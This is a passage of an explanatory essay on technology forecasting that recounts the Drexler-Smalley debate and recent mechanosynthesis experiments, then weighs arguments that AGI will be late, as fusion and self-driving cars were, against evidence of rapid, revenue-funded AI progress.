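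Drexler replied in an open letter, and Chemical & Engineering News published his full exchange with Smalley as Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. The arms he proposed would hold a reactive molecule by one end, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its other atoms in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

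Smalley took up the example of enzymes. An assembler that used something like them would need water, he wrote, and a machine that works in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials modern industry depends on. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factory contained no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, instead of water and random motion. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the angle, the molecules or the surrounding atoms, or choose something else to build. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably were anything but "a very, very short list".

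Smalley's argument about fingers was weak, because it attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. His point about the short list was much better. Drexler had good reasons to expect some reactions to work, but he needed enough of them to build arms, bearings, motors and conveyors, and in 2003 nobody could say how many would work. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

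### Surfaces, friction and a design that fights its surroundings

Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), raised objections that apply to the machinery as well as the chemistry. One is that atoms may not stay where the designer put them. In a gear a few nanometers across, a large share of the atoms are at or near the surface, where fewer neighboring atoms hold them in place. The outer layers of a very small diamond sphere, for instance, can rearrange into graphite.

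Drexler's supporters reply that this happens to bare diamond, and that capping the surface with hydrogen prevents it. Adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond and covered in hydrogen, is stable enough to melt at 270°C and crystallize again intact. But adamantane is one small cage, and a gearbox has many more places where atoms could shift into a more stable arrangement.

Jones also worried about friction. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so rubbing parts could waste much of their energy as heat. Drexler expects the hard surfaces in a bearing to slide past each other almost freely if the spacing of their atoms doesn't match. His book *Nanosystems* also claims that engineers could remove about 100 kilowatts of heat from a cubic centimeter of machinery. Nobody could check how much heat such a bearing would produce without a working one.

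Jones's broadest objection was to Drexler's style of design. The molecular machines in cells are soft and wet, and they use the random jostling and stickiness that Drexler's stiff machines have to resist. Jones thought engineers would do better to copy the cell's machines. He told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

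### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress ordered one. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published the review in 2006 as four pages of a larger report on federal nanotechnology spending.

The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but, according to Open Philanthropy, it concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of the systems he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found the work hard to judge because Drexler was neither running experiments, as scientists do, nor designing something that engineers could build soon. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory.

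Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its report covered the subject in only two pages and relied on a handful of sources, and Open Philanthropy thought it was mainly criticizing the assemblers described in *Engines of Creation*. The 2006 review is the better guide. It took the calculations seriously but still declined to give a speed or an error rate, and nobody could derive an arrival date without those.

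### The money went to nanomaterials

Drexler's supporters point out that hardly anyone paid for the experiments. In 2000 President Bill Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative with about $500 million. Many politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's version of nanotechnology, according to The New Atlantis (2004). By 2015 the initiative's annual budget was more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort anywhere to develop molecular manufacturing.

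J. Storrs Hall, who worked in nanotechnology before writing about flying cars, blames academic politics. In his account, as reported by The Roots of Progress, the new money led researchers in neighboring fields to relabel their work as nanotechnology. They then attacked the original idea, which competed with their projects for grants and made those projects look modest. Drexler puts more weight on the belief that the technology was impossible, which he called a "dangerous illusion". He also argued that the initiative had the wrong structure, because a molecular factory is a large engineering project and separate science projects would never produce one.

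Fear also played a part. *Engines of Creation* had warned that self-replicating machines might consume the living world, and this "grey goo" scenario inspired a 2002 thriller by Michael Crichton. Smalley was a leading advocate of the national initiative and worried that such stories would turn the public against it. This gave him a reason to want Drexler's machines to be impossible, although it doesn't make his chemistry wrong.

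The money clearly went elsewhere, but the initiative is a poor explanation for the whole delay. It began 19 years after Drexler's first paper, and no large program had taken up the idea in that time. The initiative was also American, and Europe and Japan, which fund science through their own systems, didn't build assemblers either.

Many scientists stayed away for the simpler reason that they saw no workable first step. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress was slow mainly because the science was hard, although he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He also argued that ordinary nanoscience had tested many of the ideas in *Nanosystems*, even if nobody did the work in Drexler's name.

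Funders and advocates were partly waiting for each other, because funders wanted a demonstration before they would pay for a program and advocates needed money to produce one. Drexler could point only to a book. Fusion's planners had less of this problem because, when they asked for billions of dollars in 1976, they could point to a tokamak that held hot plasma and to a series of larger machines that should hold it better.

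### The small efforts

A few people did try. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997 to build an assembler, ended up selling nanomaterials and laboratory tools. In 2007 Drexler helped produce a roadmap for the field, but Rintamaki says nobody funded the roadmap.

In Britain, the physicist Philip Moriarty doubted that the method could ever build large objects out of any chosen material, but he thought the basic chemistry deserved a test. In 2008 he won a public grant of about $3 million to attempt mechanosynthesis with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. The same year, other researchers published a detailed theoretical set of tools for building diamond. As of 2024, Rintamaki, who hopes to see the technology built, could find no published experiment that directly followed up on those proposed tools.

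The organizations devoted to the subject were tiny. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. The national initiative received ten times that much in 2015 alone. A decade after the 2006 review, nobody had run the program that Drexler wanted, even on a modest scale.

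Researchers had not settled on what to build, and more money would not have resolved this. At a workshop described by the Foresight Institute (2023), they were still choosing among basic designs, including a molecular 3D printer, molecular building blocks and assembly with a scanning microscope. Even the advocates' own list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, describes feasibility as not yet demonstrated.

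Private investors are now funding something with a similar sales pitch. In October 2026 the Californian company Atomic Machines announced it had raised $250 million for a "Matter Compiler", which builds tiny devices directly from computer code. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that the devices' smallest features measure a few microns, thousands of times the width of an atom. The company's first product is a power switch for data centers. Once again, funding has gone to a larger and easier technology that customers can use soon.

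### What the experts thought

For its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the field. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though some doubted particular parts of Drexler's scheme. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the MIT researcher Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer.

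This is thin evidence. Two of the five were committed advocates, and the report's author had worked with Drexler at Oxford. It does show that informed people disagreed less about the physics than about the timing. A decade from 2015 has passed without the investment or the agreement that the forecast depended on, so it would be unfair to call the forecast wrong, but it is also hard to call it useful. The fusion planners of 1976 attached conditions to their dates too, but they specified which machines they would build and what each would cost.

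### Moving atoms

The xenon atoms that IBM researchers arranged in 1989, near absolute zero, were barely bonded to the surface. A machine part needs strong chemical bonds. In 2003, the year of the debate, a Japanese team used an atomic force microscope at 78 kelvin (about −195°C) to press single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important papers in the field because mechanical force alone broke and made the bonds. But this was still far from building anything, and a year later Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, still described the positional assembly of molecular parts as in its infancy.

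One obstacle was the microscope's tip. Operators could see the surface they were working on but seldom knew how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged, so they could not rely on the tip to react the same way twice. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, solved this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes scattering tall, identical molecules over a silicon surface and replacing the sharp tip with a flat-topped silicon chip. Each molecule then acts as a tip of known structure, and the chip's flat top is the surface to build on.

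The molecule has three legs, a body and a head. The body is an adamantane cage with one carbon atom swapped for germanium, and the head is a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. To use it, the operators knock off the iodine with a voltage, which exposes a highly reactive carbon. They turn the voltage off, lower the chip toward the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometers, and pull it back until an image shows a change.

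In the company's first test, the carbon pair pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the chip in 27 of 28 trials. The tool is very close to the hydrogen-removal tool that MIT Technology Review described in 1997, which also had two carbon atoms at its end, but the company used it on silicon rather than diamond. The theorists had picked a working reaction 28 years before anyone showed it in this form.

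The next step was to add atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface to make a landing site. They pressed a pair of carbon atoms into the site, and the pair stayed there after withdrawal in 184 of 197 attempts. They placed nine pairs this way to form an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs to old ones, making chains of four carbon atoms, and combined the steps to make an eight-atom pattern. Each of the pattern's four steps worked between 84 and 97 percent of the time, so the whole pattern should succeed about 70 percent of the time.

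In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, with no hydrogen and no prepared landing site. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a new tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium, which strengthened the bond to the head. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin.

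| Experiment | What the operators did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1989 | Slid loosely held xenon atoms across nickel | 35 atoms |
| Japanese team, 2003 | Removed and replaced silicon atoms by pressing | Single atoms |
| Barrera and colleagues | Pulled hydrogen off silicon | 27 of 28 trials |
| Cowie and colleagues | Placed carbon pairs on prepared silicon | 18 atoms in one pattern |
| Blue and colleagues | Pulled atoms out of bare silicon | About 10 atoms in one pattern |

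These results answer part of Smalley's case by showing that chemistry this precise works on dry surfaces in a vacuum, without enzymes. He was right that pushing molecules together often produces the wrong reaction, as the first tool did on bare silicon. But the team fixed this as Drexler had suggested, by changing the tool and preparing the surface. Only a few such reactions have been shown so far, and each new one has taken careful design.

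They also give Jones some support. When the operators removed silicon atoms from bare silicon, the neighboring atoms often rearranged themselves, sometimes while the microscope was scanning them. But on the hydrogen-covered surface, the carbon pairs stayed put for days to weeks, which fits the advocates' claim that capping a surface keeps it stable.

Theory was a limited guide even to these simple steps. Whether a carbon pair stays on the chip depends on which of two bonds breaks as the tool pulls away. Cowie and colleagues calculated the bond strengths as 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts, which slightly favored the pair leaving with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed. The two strengths were too close for the calculation to be reliable, so the team had to find out by experiment.

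The project is also the best evidence that lack of effort explains part of the delay. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, funded it. Each paper has more than 40 authors, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on Drexler's ideas for decades. When a team of this size made a serious attempt, the first steps worked. The same team might not have managed this in 1992, with the microscopes and computers of the time.

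Drexler's preferred route, through soft molecules, has also made progress. Foresight Institute's *Using DNA nanotechnology to position molecules with atomic precision* describes a hinge of folded DNA, built by Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich, that sets the distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.05 nanometers. The hinge works in water at room temperature, which no scanning microscope in the table did. But it adjusts distance only within a single structure, and DNA is too soft to serve as a rigid arm.

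### The distance to an assembler

Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to Drexler's factory: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure made by it, motors, assemblers, and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa experiments have clearly reached the first and started on the second. Their patterns are flat or nearly flat, and have no moving parts. The arm that places the atoms is still a laboratory microscope, working in a vacuum at very low temperatures. Each molecular tool works once, and then the operators have to move to a fresh one.

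Reliability is just as far off. Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93 percent, across all the steps of the eight-atom pattern. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand. Drexler's 4-million-atom arm would take 2 million steps at two atoms per step, and an even chance of building it perfectly would require an error rate of no more than about one in 3 million steps. The silicon-removal tool worked 163 times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

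Builders may not need such perfection if they can repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues once knocked a silicon atom loose by accident and then picked it up with another tool. Software may help with the slow work of aiming and checking. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

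Fusion researchers could plot the triple product against time to see how fast they were approaching ignition. Nanotechnology has no comparable record, because its first repeatable building steps are about a year old. Drexler's arm has roughly 220,000 times as many atoms as the X, which is about 18 doublings. If the number of atoms in the largest structure doubles every year, it will match the arm's in the mid-2040s, but if it doubles every five years, it won't do so until after 2110. Nothing in *Nanosystems* helps a forecaster choose between these two rates.

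## The view that AI will be late in the same way

People who expect AI to be late can accept that human-level AI is possible. Fusion power and flying cars are possible too, yet ITER and the eVTOL makers are years behind schedule despite billions of dollars in funding. On this view, a forecaster can know that a technology is physically possible and well funded and still know little about when it will arrive, and the dates people predict are usually too early.

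AI researchers have also made overoptimistic forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

AI could be late because researchers take longer than expected to build it, as with fusion, or because people are slow to adopt it, as with IPv6 internet addresses. A forecaster can be right about one of these delays and wrong about the other.

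### The comparison with fusion

A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, makes its case by comparing two unnamed technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of thinking.) Scientists fully understand the laws behind technology A, agree on a blueprint, and have a worldwide consortium with tens of billions of dollars to build it. For technology B, nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether it will work. The existing blueprints are generally expected to fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars, which people often call too expensive.

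In the post, Technology A is fusion and Technology B is AGI. The post concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. It also gives fusion less than an even chance of producing net energy by 2035, which was ITER's target at the time.

One commenter objected that the track records differ, because fusion experts keep underestimating the difficulty while AI experts keep overestimating it. The reply was that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, the Victorian computer pioneer. Another commenter thought the post should have compared the whole cost of ITER with everything AI researchers spend on chips, not with the cost of training one AI model. The same commenter denied that scientists agree tokamaks will produce useful power. The poster replied that nearly all fusion scientists think a tokamak can exceed scientific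 breakeven, which is probably true but a much weaker claim.

Another objection was that fusion itself is easy, as the hydrogen bomb showed, and only controlling it is hard. AGI might be more like the bomb, since nobody has to hold it in a narrow range of conditions to keep it running. Someone else noted that nobody built Hitler's planned European railway, with tracks three meters apart, although it needed no major new technology, while smartphones became widespread although hardly anyone had planned them.

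The premise about money is now badly out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the big cloud companies have sharply increased their capital spending, and Google alone now spends more in a year than ITER has cost since it began. Informed people also now disagree about whether existing designs will fail no matter how far they are scaled up.

The poster is still right that no theory lets anyone calculate in advance what an AI system of a given design will be able to do, but this matters less than the post suggests. Understanding the fusion reaction didn't help anyone in 1955 predict when fusion power would arrive, and AI engineers have made great progress by trial and error. The poster's best reply was that physical laws let fusion researchers rule out many approaches. AI researchers mostly can't do that, so a forecaster can't rule out a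 hidden obstacle either.

### Airplanes and rockets

Rodney Brooks thinks there is such an obstacle. In surveys about human-level AI, he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, explains why by comparing AI with flight. In his analogy, the AI research that began in 1956 produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders. Around 2010, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, supplied the equivalent of an engine light enough for powered flight. Airplanes later transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to have effects on that scale.

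In this analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. Engineers could have improved airplanes for a century without getting there, because wings need air. They had to invent rockets, which work on different principles.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, the speed needed to reach orbit would double too. The rocket equation shows how much this matters:

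launch mass / final mass = e^(v / u)

In this equation, v is the speed the rocket must gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. If v is about 9.4 kilometers a second, including losses on the way up, and u is 4.4, which is close to the best that chemical fuels can do, the ratio is about 8. On a planet twice as wide as Earth it is about 70, and on one four times as wide it is about 5,000. A project that looks hard can therefore be hopeless if we have moderately underestimated the size of the problem. Brooks thinks we know as little about the size of the AI problem as people knew about Moon rockets two hundred years ago.

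Brooks's analogy is a good warning against false confidence but weak evidence that AGI is far off. Brooks himself says that he started with the belief and then found an analogy to fit it. The analogy also offers no way to recognize the AI equivalent of a rocket. AI developers have changed their methods a great deal since 2010, and they could invent the missing principle while selling products based on the old one. A commenter on the essay argued that there is only empty space between an airplane's ceiling and the Moon, but there are many useful things to build between today's AI and a human mind, and some of them may be parts of the final machine.

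AI's present methods may have a limit, but if AI were near it, progress should be slowing. Progress wasn't slowing in November 2026, when the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Ten conditions and a very small number

Brooks gives no probability, but Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave one in 2023, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can learn nearly any human task, including physical work, and do it for no more than about $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

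| Condition, to be met by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies can make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution or trouble caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
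| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1.1 percent and the last five to about 38 percent, which gives 0.4 percent overall.

A critic, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, called the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to go right together. He compared it to giving the sum of five random numbers a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the assumption that each number has to beat its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one. In AI, much better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

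Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional on success at earlier steps, so they already account for one success making the next more likely. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that AI could transform the world without meeting all ten conditions. For example, an AI that did most scientific research but couldn't lay bricks wouldn't meet them all, yet few people would say that AI had arrived late.

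Another commenter pointed out that the list includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. An international race might speed up progress, or an early, expensive AGI might make the key discoveries itself. If three such events each have a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on track, the total probability rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. According to the reply, including such events was "very reasonable" and led to much higher numbers.

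A reader who gives each of the five technical conditions a 90 percent chance still gets an overall probability of only about 22 percent, because wars, regulation and other disruptions also have to be avoided. Progress since 2023 doesn't refute the original estimate, which allows for AI that is superhuman at some things and poor at others. But that progress does make the 60 percent chance given to the algorithms look low, and data center construction is well ahead of what most people expected in 2023.

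Sanders also gave a good reason to expect uneven progress. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and determine who won. Nobody can simulate swimming lessons this well, so an AI instructor would have to learn by teaching real children, without letting any of them drown. His main example was driving.

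### Self-driving cars

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience it, which implies 2017 at the latest. The most common forecast then became 2020. In 2018 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, announced that driverless Jaguars would start joining its service in 2020. It planned up to 20,000 of them in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

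Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Other companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

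Waymo is now expanding quickly. In September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it had added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities, up from the five that Brooks counted in 2025. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or about one for every 760 Californians. It is also about a twentieth of the million daily trips that Waymo had in mind in 2018. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in the state, which makes it harder for the service to pay for itself.

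The forecast of 2020 was right for a driverless taxi service in one suburb, but much too early for driverless cars as a common way to travel. The technology did what its developers promised, but several years late and on a small scale. This supports the general claim that AI forecasts tend to be too early, though a delay of five or ten years is much shorter than fusion's.

Much of the delay in self-driving cars came from rare events, such as snow or a box falling off a truck ahead, two examples given by the British magazine Prospect. A self-driving car needs experience of thousands of such situations, which seldom occur in ordinary driving. Sanders points out that simulations are imperfect, so companies have to send out real fleets and pay people to supervise the cars and label what they record. The required standard is also very high, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each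 road death. A car that handles 99.9 percent of situations falls far short of it.

These causes don't apply equally to all of AI. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a piece of code immediately, and a wrong attempt does almost no harm. If driving is the right model, AI should arrive early in maths and coding and late in managing a building site. That is roughly how things looked in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd. They include a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

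### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that even if the gap closes and AI can do the messy work too, its effects on the economy would still take decades. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, so they still consider AI important.

They divide the path from research to impact into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage can only go so fast. A model that passes the bar exam isn't yet a legal product, because lawyers' daily work differs from exam questions and clients need the product to be right nearly every time. Once a good product exists, people have to learn to use it. Then organizations, and sometimes laws, have to adapt to it.

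The last stage can be the slowest. Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, uses the electrification of factories as an example. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

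Radiology shows how a forecast can be wrong even if the technology does well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, and Narayanan cites projections that their numbers will grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because they still beat AI at any particular skill. Part of the explanation may be that medicine is usually slow to adopt technology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before it is widely used. Programmers, by comparison, took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release.

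Better AI would not refute this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so the results that have overtaken Brooks's examples do not count against their main argument. They do make some predictions that better AI could disprove, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

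The main dispute is whether capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out both positions. People who expect rapid adoption argue that an advanced AI could learn on the job and fit into an existing organization as a new employee does, without the rebuilding that factories needed to use electric motors. Their opponents reply that regulators, courts and power grids would still work at their usual speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that although the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that they will continue to follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

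One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is evidence both for and against their view. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In 2025 OpenAI added a switch that chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. People had been slow to change their habits, as the theory predicts, but the switch let them use the new models without changing those habits.

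### How widely people use AI in late 2026

AI has spread very fast, measured by the number of people who have tried it. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI, which produces text and images, reached nearly 53 percent of the population in three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the figure for the personal computer after three years. The comparison with the personal computer somewhat favors AI, because a computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free.

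Regular use at work is much less common. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. Narayanan quotes an earlier estimate that Americans used AI for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all their working hours.

Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on how use is measured. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of surveyed organizations use AI somewhere. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) put the share of US businesses at only a quarter, though above 60 percent in computing and publishing. The Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, and most American firms are small, but that explains only part of the gap. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which applies a stricter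 test to the largest US companies, found that adoption had more than quadrupled since 2022, but from only 5 percent.

AI has had the least effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also fits a more optimistic theory, the "J-curve", in which companies lose productivity while they reorganize around a new technology and gain it back later. Both theories predict weak early results, so these figures can't yet show which is right.

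They also aren't evidence about when AGI will arrive. A laboratory can build the AI of 2028 while other companies are still working out how to use the AI of 2026, as long as investors keep funding it. The S&P 500 study found that adoption was slow outside the technology sector but "very aggressive" within it, where most AI research takes place.

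## The view that AI is a different kind of case

The strongest argument that AI is different starts from the fact that companies already sell it. Fusion's planners in 1976 and K. Eric Drexler in 1992 were forecasting machines that nobody had built. Outside groups test new versions of AI systems every few months, so forecasters can see what the systems do now and how fast they are improving, and don't have to reason from what physics allows. Each version also earns money that helps pay for the next.

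A record of improvement doesn't by itself show that AI is a different kind of case, because fusion had one too. Fusion's triple product rose steeply until 1995 and then stalled, largely because the next machine was very expensive and the earlier ones had earned nothing. The argument that AI is different therefore depends on both measured improvement and revenue that helps pay for further development.

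### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, the evaluation group based in Berkeley, California. In March of that year, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI model six tries at each task and fits a curve to the results:

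P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance or better only on tasks of 5 hours or less. The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

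The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months, but the 1-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

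If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. Nanotechnology has no comparable trend to extend.

### Puzzles and proofs

AI has improved as quickly on other tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

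That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The rise took eight months whether it is measured on the adapted or the standard setup. The standard scores are better for comparing companies, while the adapted score is a better guide to what a model can do once engineers have built suitable software around it.

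In mathematics, AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so no company could have trained a model on the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. In November, a proof that also relied on AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

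### A product that pays for its successor

AI developers have been earning money from unfinished versions of what they want to build. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he covered. The growth rate rose mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total. By Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. At that rate, they take in more every eight weeks than private fusion companies have raised since 2021.

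Revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long. Two more years of that growth would turn $100 billion into $6.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of the American economy. Revenue also isn't profit, and the companies still need investors. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express put spending on data centers and chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

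But even slower growth would leave AI in a much better position than fusion was. The 1976 fusion plan needed Congress to approve 21 budgets in a row before anyone received any electricity. Someone who buys an AI coding assistant can use it immediately, whether or not human-level AI ever arrives. AI developers therefore don't need their customers to believe in human-level AI, and missing a target date for it wouldn't by itself end the funding.

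### Models that help build models

Unlike a tokamak, AI may also speed up its own development by helping to build its successor. Rodriguez describes this process, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

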